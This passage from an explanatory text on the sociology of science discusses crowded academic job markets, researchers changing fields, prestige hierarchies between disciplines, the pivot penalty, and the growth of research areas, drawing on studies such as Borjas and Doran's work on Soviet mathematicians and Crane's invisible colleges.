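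In 1930 the psychologists sent the ministries their own petition. They asked for separate full professorships in philosophy, education and psychology at every university, and conceded that one person could no longer teach both philosophy and psychology. This was in effect the separation that the philosophers had demanded in 1913.

Mulligan thinks Kusch overstates the break between philosophy and experimental psychology. In the 1920s, Wolfgang Köhler and Kurt Koffka, who studied how people perceive organised wholes, and Karl Bühler in Vienna were distinguished experimentalists and also philosophers who based their philosophy on their experiments. The hybrid role therefore continued after the war in a few places, although Mulligan agrees that such work was not prominent in mainstream university philosophy.

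An independent psychology did turn towards practical work, as Wundt predicted, but he was wrong about unemployment. *From Science to Therapy*, a history of psychology in Germany, records that the country had ten psychological institutes at public universities at the end of the nineteenth century. In 1999 a law made psychology a prerequisite for training in psychotherapy, and by 2020 Germany had 100,000 psychology students.

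The German evidence supports a narrower version of role hybridization. A hybrid role existed, and the prestige of natural science helps explain why philosophers as well as a physiologist wanted it. Better job prospects in philosophy may explain Wundt's move, but they do not explain why the founders as a group took up the role.

Ben-David and Collins also said little about the philosophers already in the discipline, who appear in their account mainly as people with low standing and posts to fill. Whether newcomers who refuse to conform stay as a branch of the host discipline or form a separate one depends partly on how the hosts react, and in Germany the philosophers made staying difficult. But the philosophers could not have produced a new discipline on their own. If the army, industry and the technical universities had not wanted psychologists, the purifiers might only have put them out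 of work.

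## Crowded job markets as a reason to change field

The argument over Wundt's generation depended on whether philosophy had more openings than physiology. Later researchers have studied the same kind of question using far better data than lists of German chairs, and in one case using something close to an experiment. A field is crowded when it has many candidates for each post. A field with eighty candidates for ten jobs is equally crowded whether it trained too many students or its universities cut hiring.

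### How professors crowd their own field

Academic fields tend to become crowded because the people who hold the posts also train the candidates. Suppose a department has ten professors who each serve for 20 years, and four of its students earn doctorates every year. In 20 years it produces 80 graduates for ten posts. If other departments do the same and the number of posts stays constant, only one graduate in eight can succeed a professor, regardless of how able the graduates are.

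Ghaffarzadegan, Xue and Larson (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, borrowed the term "basic reproduction number" (R0) from epidemiology, where it means the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. They used it for the number of doctorates that one professor supervises in a career. They estimated it at 7.8 for engineering in the United States, so 12.8% of graduates could get academic posts there in a steady state.

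Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, repeated the calculation for 2006 to 2021. They counted professors who had permanent posts (tenure) or were on the tenure track, which leads to one:

R0 = (doctorates awarded in a year ÷ professors) × 20.

The average R0 was 8.1, or roughly one post for every eight graduates. Figures for single branches of engineering are less reliable. Environmental engineering had the highest R0, at 17.3, while departments of civil and environmental engineering had 3.7. Some of that gap arises because a university can report its environmental engineers under either heading. When Roy and colleagues pooled these departments with civil engineering, they got 6.3.

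R0 overstates the competition for professorships if many graduates do not want them, an objection *Discover* magazine raised to the original calculation. Fewer than half of the 3,253 graduate students in a *Nature* survey wanted a long-term academic career. If only four of a professor's eight graduates want the job, it has four candidates rather than eight. Computer science departments in engineering schools had an R0 of about 8 in the most recent years, close to the figure for engineering as a whole, but a graduate who would rather work for a software company has no reason to feel crowded.

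However, unsuccessful candidates may try again. *Market share and recent hiring trends in anthropology faculty positions* gives the example of 500 new anthropologists competing for 100 jobs each year. After five years, as many as 2,000 could still be looking. A constant yearly surplus of graduates therefore makes the number of job seekers grow until people give up.

The assumption that the number of posts stays constant matters most. The model in *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering* adds the posts that people vacate to the new ones that universities create. In a field of 1,000 professors who each serve for 20 years, 50 leave every year. If universities are also expanding the field by 6% a year, they create 60 more posts, for a total of 110 openings. When the expansion stops, openings drop to 50, although no professor has lost a job. Students who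 began their doctorates during the expansion then find fewer than half the openings they had reason to expect.

### Staying, moving or leaving research

Braun's formula for scientific migration includes the chance that a new field will become established. We can examine the effect of crowding by replacing that chance with a scientist's chance of getting a permanent post, and by adding a third option, leaving research.

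Let q be the chance of a permanent post in the old field and r the chance in the new one. Let V be the value of such a post and B the value of the best job outside research. Anyone who competes for a post spends years in temporary jobs, at a cost W, and changing field adds a retraining cost C. The options are then worth:

- Staying: qV + (1 − q)B − W
- Changing field: rV + (1 − r)B − W − C
- Leaving research: B

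Suppose a permanent post is worth 100 and an outside job 60, and scientists who don't get a post take an outside job. Waiting years for a post takes away 10, and retraining takes away another 5. If the chance of a post is one in two in each field, staying is worth 70, changing field 65 and leaving research immediately 60, so the scientist stays. If crowding cuts the chance in the old field to one in eight, staying is worth only 55 and changing field becomes the best choice. But if the chance in the new field is only one in four, changing field is also worth 55, and leaving research is best.

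Changing field is better than staying when (r − q)(V − B) > C, and better than leaving research when r(V − B) > W + C. The chance of a post in the old field, q, appears only in the first condition. Crowding can therefore give a scientist a reason to leave a field, but the choice between another field and another career then depends on what each offers.

### Filled chairs in German physiology

Zloczower (1966), in *Career opportunities and the growth of scientific discovery in 19th century Germany*, linked the rise and decline of German physiology to its job market. While universities were creating chairs in physiology, young scientists had good reason to enter the field and try to make a discovery. Once the universities had filled the chairs, the rate of discovery declined.

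The sequence fits the crowding theory but does not prove it. A science can also slow down because researchers have already solved the problems its methods suit, and that could have happened to physiology at about the time its chairs filled up. Any count of discoveries also depends on what later writers thought worth listing.

A physiologist late in the century also could not easily escape by changing discipline. In *Enrollment expansion and academic overcrowding*, Titze (1982) describes an oversupply of candidates for academic careers in the 1880s and 1890s that spread to almost all disciplines and included university teachers. In the payoff model, r was falling along with q.

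To tell whether scientists leave a field because it is crowded or because it is short of good problems, researchers would need a case in which many newcomers entered some fields and not others, for reasons unrelated to the fields' prospects. The collapse of the Soviet Union came close to providing such a case in mathematics.

### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

For decades the Soviet authorities opened mathematicians' letters to and from the West and required special permission to publish abroad. Soviet and American mathematicians therefore developed different strengths. Between 1984 and 1989, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) used these differences to study what happened when the two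 groups suddenly began to compete.

Just over 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and 336 of them settled in the United States. They were few beside the 29,392 American mathematicians in the study, but they published an average of 27.2 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 6.8 for the Americans. In the ten fields where Soviet mathematics had been relatively strongest, their papers equaled about 12% of the output of other established mathematicians in the United States. The figure stayed below 4% in the ten fields where American mathematics had been relatively strongest.

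To measure exposure, Borjas and Doran compared each American's papers from before 1990 with Soviet papers across 63 fields. One of their measures was an index of similarity:

D = 1 − ½ Σ |a − s|.

Here a is the share of the American's papers in a field, s is the share of Soviet papers in that field, and Σ means adding up the differences for all fields. Suppose there were only two fields, and an American wrote 80% of their papers on statistics and 20% on differential equations, while the Soviet shares were 10% and 90%. Each difference is 0.7, half their sum is also 0.7, and D is 0.3. D would be 1 for a mathematician whose papers matched the Soviet pattern exactly, and 0 for one who worked only in fields with no Soviet papers. The study also used the correlation between the two sets of shares, and an index that gave more weight to the fields with the most Soviet papers.

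Borjas and Doran then compared the same people's work before and after 1992, allowing for their experience and for changes in mathematics as a whole. They projected from earlier records that the most exposed quarter of the Americans would publish 5,062 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. This group published 4,015, about 21% fewer. The least exposed quarter published 1,253, well above its projected 901. The number of highly cited papers by the most exposed group also fell, by roughly a fifth on one measure.

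Their best-known estimate, that the influx cut output by around a third, is for a mathematician whose choice of fields matched the Soviet pattern perfectly, compared with one whose choice had no correlation with it. Among the ten Americans who had published most before 1990, the highest correlation was 0.63, and several were near zero. The average loss was therefore much smaller than a third.

The newcomers' own papers filled most of the gap, so the Americans and the émigrés together published about as much as the Americans alone would have been expected to. Departments that trained doctoral students barely grew, employing 6,008 full-time mathematicians with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. The chair of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all refused.

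### Who lost their position

At any given point in a career, a mathematician whose fields matched the Soviet pattern perfectly was about 50% more likely to stop publishing than one whose fields had no correlation with it. Mathematicians in their first ten years of research accounted for most of this effect. The same difference in overlap was associated with a 17-percentage-point higher chance of moving to another institution.

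The evidence that crowding pushed people into less productive institutions is weaker. Among those who moved, mathematicians from institutions that later hired an émigré went to places that had published about 91% fewer papers. But leading universities hired many of the émigrés, and people who leave leading universities usually move somewhere less productive anyway. Greater overlap with Soviet research was also associated with larger falls in institutional output, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

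Students whose American advisers worked on Soviet-style problems also suffered, publishing less if they graduated after 1992. Students of the émigrés published more than other graduates of the same institutions, but they made up only about 3% of students, and a rough calculation suggests that the losses outweighed the gains.

### Moving away from the crowd

Some American mathematicians responded by changing fields. Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, tracked these moves by the fields of their papers. They classed the ten fields with the most Soviet papers as Soviet-style and the other 63 as American-style, then sorted the Americans by the field of their first paper.

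Before the Soviet Union collapsed, mathematicians who had started in Soviet-style fields wrote 30% to 35% of their later papers on American-style subjects. By 2005 that share had risen to about 50%. Mathematicians who had started in American-style fields wrote about 20% of their later papers on Soviet-style subjects, a share that stayed the same or fell slightly. After allowing for experience and lasting differences between individuals, Borjas and Doran estimated that the tendency to leave Soviet-style research had risen by about 12 percentage points.

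The arrivals could have had the opposite effect, because they brought ideas as well as competition. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the *New York Times* in 1990 that a Soviet visitor could help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. If such help had mattered more than competition to most Americans, they should have moved towards the newcomers' fields.

Borjas and Doran make this argument with a simple inequality. A mathematician who chose a Soviet-style field before 1992 presumably expected to do better there than elsewhere. Call the two values M(Soviet) and M(American), the net effect of the arrivals g, and the cost of moving C. The mathematician leaves only if

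M(Soviet) + g < M(American) − C.

Since M(Soviet) was larger to begin with, this can happen only if g is below −C. So if many people left the Soviet-style fields, the harm from competition must have exceeded, for them, both the benefit of the new ideas and the cost of retraining.

Changing field could take years. For mathematicians who had started in a Soviet-style field, the average gap before their first American-style paper grew from 2.3 years before 1992 to 5.1 years afterwards. For moves in the other direction, it grew from 2.2 years to 3.4. Retraining may not explain the whole gap, because some people may have struggled to publish first and changed field as a result. The data cannot show which came first.

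The most prolific American mathematicians, roughly the top 1%, who had been publishing at least 3.5 papers a year, mostly stayed in their fields, and the influx had almost no effect on their moves. They lost less time than others when they did change field, so the time needed to retrain probably does not explain why they stayed. Borjas and Doran think these mathematicians benefited most from the newcomers' ideas. Americans entering the profession increasingly avoided the crowded fields. The share of their first papers in Soviet-style fields fell from 32.7% in 1989 to about 22% in 2007.

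### What the mathematicians' case can establish

The causal argument is strong because hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to collapse when it did. American mathematicians had chosen their subjects years earlier, without knowing that Soviet competitors would arrive, and the Soviet specialties had developed largely without regard to American demand. The most exposed group's output had been rising slightly before 1990. The losses also remained after Borjas and Doran controlled for changes specific to each field in each year, so a general loss of interest in differential equations, for example, could not explain them.

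In *Which Peers Matter*, Borjas and Doran (2014) also found strong competition between mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union and worked on the same subjects.

The job market's share of the effect is harder to determine, because Soviet mathematicians could compete for journal space and for other mathematicians' attention without emigrating. In a comparison of the ten countries with the most mathematicians, losses among exposed researchers were larger where more émigrés had settled, but also where mathematicians published more in international journals. Competition for jobs and competition for journal space both seem to have contributed.

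Mathematicians outside the United States and the former Soviet Union also moved between fields. Their tendency to leave Soviet-style research rose by 9.4 percentage points, only 3.1 points less than the American rise. The United States received a somewhat larger inflow, equal to 3.4% of its mathematical output compared with 2.0% elsewhere. From these differences, Borjas and Doran calculated that immigration accounted for about 7.5 points of the American rise. Their calculation assumes that Soviet ideas affected every country equally, so it is much less certain than the finding that mathematicians changed fields.

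### Leaving a field without joining another

The study of movement between fields shows little about where the Americans went, because it treats 63 fields as one destination. It also follows people only while they publish in mathematics, so a mathematician who became a biologist or a Wall Street analyst would disappear from the data. Within mathematics, the right destination was rarely obvious, and most fields cited one another so little that changing subject meant learning an almost separate literature.

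American physicists faced a more severe version of the problem around 1970. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, federal money paid for a rapid expansion of university physics. By the end of the 1960s, federal funding was getting tighter and universities had slowed their hiring, just as many students who had started during the boom were finishing their doctorates. As in the example of the 1,000 professors, openings could fall sharply even if no departments closed.

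The crowded job market for physicists did not create a new specialty, which suggests that crowding alone is not enough. Many physicists with valuable mathematical and technical skills needed work at the same time, but they scattered. Some took up biology or the earth sciences, but many went into industry, engineering or computing, and fewer students began doctorates in physics. Other sciences were also short of money, so permanent posts were hard to find there too.

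The best-known migration of physicists came earlier, when those who helped found molecular biology changed fields, mostly in the 1930s, 1940s and 1950s. Physicists were in great demand after the Second World War, so crowding cannot explain why some left physics then. Crowding probably best explains why people become willing to move, while a new field's intellectual appeal, prestige and ability to hire them determine whether they join it.

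### Academic jobs in the 2020s

In engineering, the estimated chance of getting a tenure-track post fell from 18.5% to 10.9% between 2006 and 2014, then levelled off at 11.3% to 12%. The table gives Roy and colleagues' estimates of the share of graduates who could not get such a post in their own field in the United States.

| Field | 2006–09 | 2018–21 |
|---|---|---|
| All engineering | 85.7% | 88.5% |
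| Biomedical engineering | 90.9% | 91.6% |
| Engineering science and engineering physics | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Computer science in engineering schools | 85.8% | 87.4% |
| Civil engineering | 80.5% | 88.3% |

The later column leaves out 2019. The figures are estimates from the reproduction formula, so they do not measure what individual graduates wanted or what happened to them. Civil engineering changed most, while biomedical engineering was already so crowded that it could not get much worse.

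In the life sciences, many people wait in temporary research posts after their doctorates. In *A Note on PhD Population Growth in Biomedical Sciences*, Ghaffarzadegan, Hawley and colleagues (2015) used the reproduction number to study the rapid growth in such posts. Physics Today's *US PhD production is flooding the market for professorships* (2016) reported fewer than one tenure-track position for every six new biomedical PhDs. It also reported that many people who enter academia outside the tenure track leave their field after four to six years.

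In 2025 the US government cancelled or froze many research grants. Harvard and several other universities stopped or restricted hiring, and some biomedical programmes admitted fewer doctoral students. A hiring freeze reduces openings immediately, but a smaller intake does not reduce the number of graduates for five years or more. People who started their doctorates before the cuts will therefore face the most crowded job market, much as the physicists of 1970 did.

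## Prestige hierarchies and how reputation transfers between fields

Two fields can have equally crowded job markets and still differ in prestige. A status gradient is a difference in prestige that affects who moves between fields and on what terms. Its effect on a scientist who moves depends on how much of their reputation carries over to the new field.

### Scientific capital

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1975), in *La spécificité du champ scientifique* ("The Specificity of the Scientific Field"), treated reputation as a kind of capital. He described a science as a set of higher and lower positions whose occupants compete for the authority to say what counts as good science. This authority combines technical ability with social power, and he thought it artificial to separate the two. For example, knowing which university a young researcher attended affects how a committee judges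 the researcher's ability.

Scientific capital is the recognition and institutional power that a scientist has accumulated. In the 1976 version of the essay, translated into Spanish as *El campo científico*, Bourdieu borrowed the physicist Fred Reif's description of how this capital grows. Good grades get a student into a well-known college, where professors write the recommendation letters that lead to graduate school and a first job. Having worked with a famous researcher then makes it easier to get the next post.

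Hagstrom described scientists' contributions as gifts for which colleagues give recognition in return. Bourdieu argued that these colleagues are also rivals. In his account, only a scientist's competitors can judge work in an advanced science, and they have the least reason to accept a new result without examining it closely.

Scientists also move to avoid competition. When too many of them work on the most prestigious problems, the average reward falls, and some turn to less prestigious problems with fewer rivals. Bourdieu added in a footnote that scientists may take their capital to a lower-ranked field because they expect a better return where competition is weaker. He cited Ben-David and Collins's physiologists as an example.

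In another footnote, Bourdieu says that the founders of new fields nearly always have a lot of capital but are in an insecure position, perhaps because people of their class or ethnic background are rare in their field. Their capital lets them try something new, and they may have less to gain by waiting for promotion. This is plausible, but he gives no figures for it.

### Recognition and institutional power after a move

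In *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason*, Bourdieu (1991) divided scientific capital into two kinds. One is recognition from competitors for particular successes, such as solving a problem they consider important. The other is authority over scientific matters, granted by an institution that is usually part of the education system. Recognition tends to turn into institutional power over time, and its holders can then use that power against newcomers. According to the summary of his 1997 lecture *Les usages sociaux de la science*, recognition is more open to challenge than institutional power, because new work often breaks with the assumptions behind earlier work.

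Scientists who change fields probably keep only part of their recognition. A chemist's colleagues know which of her papers were difficult and which were routine. If she moves to archaeology, few of her new colleagues can judge her chemistry, though they may still respect her for cruder reasons, such as her prizes and the name of her university. Her technical skill helps her more if archaeologists need it, for instance to date bones.

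Institutional power depends on the post. The editor of a chemistry journal can't decide what archaeologists publish, and loses power over what chemists publish after leaving the job. But a professor with a permanent post can often change subject and keep the same salary and laboratory, and a university president has some influence over every department. Scientists who change subject may therefore keep more of their institutional power than of their recognition, provided they can stay with the same employer.

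The influence of an outsider's general prestige should also depend on the field they enter. Bourdieu argued that entry becomes harder as a science accumulates knowledge, because a newcomer must master more before anyone will listen. People can more easily turn institutional power into scientific authority in fields that are less independent of outside powers. A famous outsider should therefore gain authority most easily in a young field whose standards are still unsettled.

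### Why some disciplines rank above others

Bourdieu argued that disciplines form a social hierarchy that strongly influences what people choose to study, and that each discipline ranks its own topics and methods. He distrusted measuring these rankings by asking experts, because every expert has a stake in the answer.

In *Status and Status Strain in the Professions* (1981), the American sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that professionals give most prestige to colleagues whose work is furthest from practical complications. A family doctor may see a patient who has chest pain, debts and a failing marriage. A heart specialist sees the same patient after someone else has reduced the problem to a heart condition, and a medical researcher may see only a tissue sample. Doctors tend to admire the specialist and the researcher more. The public is more inclined to admire people who deal directly with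 disorder, so professionals who seek their colleagues' respect may give up the work that earned them the public's respect.

*Work and honor in the law* (2001) found partial support for the idea that professionals esteem "pure" work, meaning work free of considerations from outside the profession. In a sample of Chicago lawyers, respondents did esteem such work, but they also esteemed service to large, wealthy and powerful organisations and looked down on service to individuals, especially those with little money or power. *Professional Impurities* argues more generally that some departures from purity raise a professional's status while others endanger it.

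Abbott's argument was about ranks within a profession, and it only partly extends to whole disciplines. It fits the traditional ranking of pure mathematics above applied mathematics, but not the case of Wundt's Germany, where physiology ranked above philosophy, the more abstract discipline. Abstract work probably brings prestige only when people also trust its methods.

Economics is abstract and has powerful clients. In *The Superiority of Economists*, Fourcade, Ollion and Algan (2015) describe how economists modelled their field on physics and for decades demonstrated their scientific purity by reducing arguments to equations. In a survey from the early 2000s, 77% of economics graduate students in elite programmes agreed that their subject was the most scientific of the social sciences. Economists are also among the best-paid members of American arts and science faculties, and many prominent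 ones earn money from consulting or sit on corporate boards.

Researchers can use citations to measure rank without asking people for their opinions. Fourcade and colleagues counted how often the leading American journal in each of three disciplines cited the top 25 journals in its own discipline and in each of the other two between 2000 and 2009. The table gives these counts as percentages of all the citations in each journal.

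| Citing journal | To economics | To political science | To sociology |
|---|---|---|---|
| *American Economic Review* | 40.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| *American Political Science Review* | 4.1% | 17.5% | 1.0% |
| *American Sociological Review* | 2.3% | 2.0% | 22% |

The political science journal cited economics at about five times the rate at which the economics journal cited political science. For sociology, the ratio was nearly eight to one. The sociology journal cited economics roughly 550 times, while the economics journal cited sociology roughly 90 times. Citations between sociology and political science were much more balanced.

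A gap this large probably reflects rank, but other factors could contribute. The counts leave out books, which matter more in sociology and political science, and a discipline that publishes more articles gives researchers in neighbouring fields more to cite. Many sociologists may have cited economists to criticise them. Fourcade and colleagues also point out that economists agree more about their core principles, so outsiders can more easily identify the position they want to discuss.

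Economists' attitudes to other disciplines fit the same pattern. In a 2006 survey, 57.3% of economists disagreed that interdisciplinary knowledge is generally better than knowledge from a single discipline, compared with 25.3% of sociologists and 9.6% of finance professors. Only about 44 economists replied, so the exact figure is uncertain. Finance is also highly mathematical, so its contrast with economics suggests that mathematical training alone doesn't make scholars dismissive of other fields.

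### Authority in the new field and status in the old one

Two opposed predictions have been made about scientists who move to a lower-status field. One is that they gain authority, because members of the new field respect the higher-status field and its methods. The other is that they lose status, because their former colleagues think less of the new subject and stop counting work on it toward a scientist's reputation.

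Economists who wrote about other disciplines' subjects provide some evidence for the first prediction. Fourcade and colleagues compare them to colonists who may ask the locals for guidance but usually prefer their own techniques. Economists' methods, under the name of rational choice theory, took over part of political science and law, and for a while part of sociology. During the 2000s, articles in the *American Sociological Review* cited the economist Gary Becker 41 times, while those in the *American Economic Review* mentioned Bourdieu, the most cited name in American sociology, once.

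But Becker kept his standing among economists, whose leading journal cited him 106 times in the same decade. He applied economics to new subjects, such as the family, rather than joining another discipline. This approach is safer because the author can gain a second audience without losing the first.

Both predictions can be true of the same person because they concern different audiences. Suppose two physicists take up ecology, one aged 60 with a permanent post and a major prize, and the other aged 29 on a two-year contract. Both may impress ecologists with their mathematics, and other physicists may no longer consider either of them part of the field. The older physicist can ignore that opinion, but the younger one needs a job soon and may find that physics departments discount the ecology papers while ecology departments want someone who has done fieldwork.

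The gain in authority should therefore outweigh the loss of status when the new field needs the mover's methods, has few settled standards, and offers posts to outsiders. The same should hold when the mover's position in the old field is secure, as it was for some of the well-known AI researchers who turned to AI risk. The loss should outweigh the gain when the mover still depends on former colleagues for jobs or grants, or enters a field that demands long training. Someone who moves to a higher-ranked field has to learn it without prestige from the old field to compensate.

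### The pivot penalty

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how research fares as researchers move further from their earlier work. Its main analysis covered 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015 and 1.7 million American patents granted between 1985 and 2015, according to Nature Asia.

To measure the distance of a paper from an author's earlier work, they compared the journals it cited with those the author had cited before:

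pivot = 1 − Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²).

Here a is the number of times the author's earlier papers cited a given journal, b is the number of times the new paper cites it, and Σ is the sum over all journals. If the earlier papers cited journals A and B equally often, and the new one cites A and C equally often, the pivot is 0.5. It would be 0 if the proportions had not changed and 1 if the new paper cited none of the old journals.

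Hill and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited from its field and year. Papers closest to their authors' earlier work were hits about 7.4% of the time, compared with only 2.2% for those furthest from it. Large pivots also made papers harder to publish, and the pattern was similar for patents. The penalty appeared across fields, career stages, and levels of productivity and funding, so an established reputation evidently doesn't remove it.

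The COVID-19 pandemic gave many scientists an unusually strong reason to change subject. Papers on COVID-19 generally had a high impact because so many people wanted the information, but the further their authors had moved from their previous research, the lower the impact was. Times Higher Education's *Scientists face 'pivot penalty' for changing research focus* (2025) concluded that even this level of interest was not enough to overcome the citation loss from changing subject.

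These results support the view that recognition transfers poorly between fields. They don't directly test the effect of a status gradient, because the pivot measures how far researchers move, not whether they go to a higher- or lower-ranked field. An economist who takes up sociology could have the same score as a sociologist who takes up economics. People who move to lower-ranked fields might therefore gain even if the average effect of moving is a loss. Testing this would require comparing moves of equal distance in opposite directions.

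Lost reputation can't fully explain the penalty either, since the doctoral applicants whom Xiang and colleagues studied were penalized before they had a reputation to lose. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), which reviewed an earlier draft of the pivot study, raises the possibility that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain the result, and argues that the study neglected the benefits of pivoting. Timing seems the most serious of these concerns for anyone considering a permanent move, because the pivot penalty describes individual papers, and a scientist's first paper in a new field may do badly but still teach them what they need for later ones.

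### Who enters after a leading scientist dies

The people already in a field also affect how newcomers fare. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied what happened to subfields when a leading scientist died.

"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" uses a sample of nearly 13,000 elite life scientists working in the United States, 452 of whom died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It defines about 3,000 subfields around papers by the scientists who died, using software that finds closely related articles, and compares them with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

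After a scientist died, the number of papers in the subfield by former collaborators fell by about a fifth relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by about 8%. Total output did not fall, because non-collaborators write most of the papers. Most of the additional papers came from outsiders rather than established rivals in the subfield. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

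The deaths make the causal argument fairly strong. The timing of a scientist's death usually has nothing to do with how promising the subfield is, so a sudden improvement in the available problems is unlikely to explain why newcomers arrived. Most likely, the leading scientist's presence had kept them out.

This agrees with Bourdieu's claim that established authority can hold back new work, though it often did so indirectly. When they died, few of the scientists held positions that let them block rivals' grants or papers. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader whose approach dominated the subfield. They were also less likely to enter when its remaining members were closely connected or when the dead scientist's collaborators had influence over funding and journals.

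The newcomers' success does not necessarily contradict the pivot penalty, because short moves into a subfield that has lost its leader could go well even if most long moves go badly. Many of the newcomers probably came from neighbouring parts of the life sciences, so they may not have moved far. They also arrived just after an obstacle had disappeared, whereas the pivot study includes moves made at all kinds of times.

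### How movers differ from stayers

Neither study assigned people to new fields at random, and those who chose to move may have differed from those who stayed. Some researchers move because their work is going badly. Among the American mathematicians who faced Soviet competition, for example, the most productive mostly stayed. Comparing movers with stayers in such a case would make moving look more harmful than it was. Other researchers move because they are successful enough to take the risk, which would make moving look less harmful than it was.

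Comparing papers by the same person controls for lasting differences in ability between researchers. It can't fully account for timing, because a researcher may change subject just after running out of ideas or losing a grant, when their next paper would have been weaker anyway. This is less of a problem for moves made during the pandemic, which gave many scientists a reason to change subject at once, but they still chose whether to work on COVID-19.

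Selection may also help explain why *Become a better you* found the opposite pattern when it compared scientists' early and late papers. Someone whose first papers did unusually badly has more reason to change direction, and would probably have improved anyway. One of its measures, the relative change in impact, also favours people who start low. A scientist who goes from an average of 2 citations to 4 gains 100%, while one who goes from 20 to 30 gains only 50%.

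Unsuccessful moves are also easy to miss. Someone who spends two years learning a new field and publishes nothing there contributes no paper to the pivot study, and an outsider whom a leading scientist's followers turn away may never appear in the subfield's literature. These omissions probably bias the measured penalty downward. They also make famous movers a poor guide to a junior researcher's chances, because those who tried and failed rarely became famous.

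## Invisible colleges and the growth curves of research areas

Close connections between a subfield's members can discourage outsiders from entering it, as they did after the deaths of leading life scientists. Decades earlier, Price saw such connections as a response to the growth of science, and Crane argued that they also helped to produce science's S-shaped growth curves.

### Price's circuit of colleagues

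In the 1640s, Robert Boyle wrote of an "invisible college", a circle of natural philosophers who corresponded before the Royal Society existed. Price revived the phrase in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) for an informal network of productive researchers at different institutions who exchange work before publishing it. He limited such a network to about 100 members, roughly the number of colleagues a scientist can deal with personally. In a passage that Chubin quotes, Price observed that a country's scientists had once been few enough to form a single society of this size, but by the 1960s even the smallest branches of a subject tended to exceed it.

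*Invisible college* (Harvey, 2012) reproduces Price's description of how these groups worked. Members sent one another drafts and arranged invitations to research centres and summer schools, where they could work together briefly. Within a few years, all the people who mattered in the subject had worked with one another. Price thought they were more loyal to the group than to their employers. He also warned that the groups tended to grow more powerful, which could weaken fields and countries that had no such groups.

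### Crane's surveys

Crane tested the idea on rural sociologists who studied how farmers adopt new practices and on mathematicians who studied finite groups. Harvey reports samples of 221 authors in rural sociology and 102 in mathematics. Crane looked at who had taught whom, who had published together, and whom the scientists named as contacts and influences in a questionnaire.

In her 1969 article on the rural sociologists, Crane found that they named people who had never published in the research area as often as people who had, which suggests that the area was not a closed group. But she also traced indirect ties, and found that links to one or more of the highly productive scientists connected less productive ones to a large network.

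A network of this kind can connect everyone even if most of its members have never spoken to one another. Suppose an area has 100 researchers, of whom five are leaders who all know one another, and each of the other 95 knows one leader. Only 105 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or about 2%, know each other directly, but a chain of acquaintances joins every pair. Crane compared such a network to a "social circle", a term the sociologist Charles Kadushin used for a group with no clear boundary. She contrasted it with a "school", whose members accept a leader's ideas uncritically and may start their own journal to avoid outside referees.

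In *Invisible Colleges* (1972), Crane matched four stages of growth to the social organisation she expected at each.

| Stage | State of knowledge | Social organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A striking discovery provides a model for later work | Little or none |
| 2 | Researchers apply the model, and publications grow exponentially | Groups of collaborators, linked by an invisible college |
| 3 | They have solved the main problems, anomalies appear, and growth slows | More specialisation and more controversy |
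| 4 | The subject is exhausted or in crisis | Membership declines |

Personal contact matters most in the second stage, when a few leaders recruit students and collaborators who then recruit others. The number of newcomers therefore rises with the number of members. Crane argued that areas with few personal ties grow linearly instead. That would happen if people found the subject independently, by reading journals, at a constant rate.

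Later arrivals may also find less to discover. Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer (1969), in *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques*, examined 25 years of publications in one area of sociology. About a third of the innovations had appeared by the time 5% of the authors had published. The earliest authors therefore produced at least nine times as many innovations per person as later authors.

### The logistic equation

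Let N be the number of people working in an area, K the largest number it can support, and r the yearly rate at which each member brings in others while the area is nearly empty. In logistic growth, the number who join each year is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

At first N/K is close to zero, so growth is almost exponential. As N approaches K, the term in brackets approaches zero and growth stops. The ceiling might reflect a shortage of problems, jobs or suitable people, and the equation is the same in each case.

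To solve it, put everything that contains N on one side:

dN/N + dN/(K − N) = r dt.

Integrating both sides gives ln[N/(K − N)] = rt + a constant. If the area starts with N₀ people, this rearranges to

N(t) = K / (1 + Ae^(−rt)), where A = (K − N₀)/N₀.

A research area grows fastest when its membership, N, is half its maximum size, K. The number of people joining each year is proportional to N × (K − N), and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. If K is 1,000 and the growth rate, r, is 0.5 a year, 45 people a year join when the area has 100 members, 125 when it has 500, and 45 when it has 900. An area that starts with 10 members takes about nine years to reach 500, after which its growth slows.

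### Why early counts cannot reveal the ceiling

The table compares this area with one whose ceiling is ten times higher and whose growth rate is very slightly lower. Both start with 10 people.

| Year | K = 1,000, r = 0.50 | K = 10,000, r = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 |
| 3 | 43 | 43 |
| 4 | 69 | 71 |
| 5 | 110 | 115 |
| 10 | 600 | 1,185 |
| 15 | 948 | 6,090 |
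| 20 | 996 | 9,475 |

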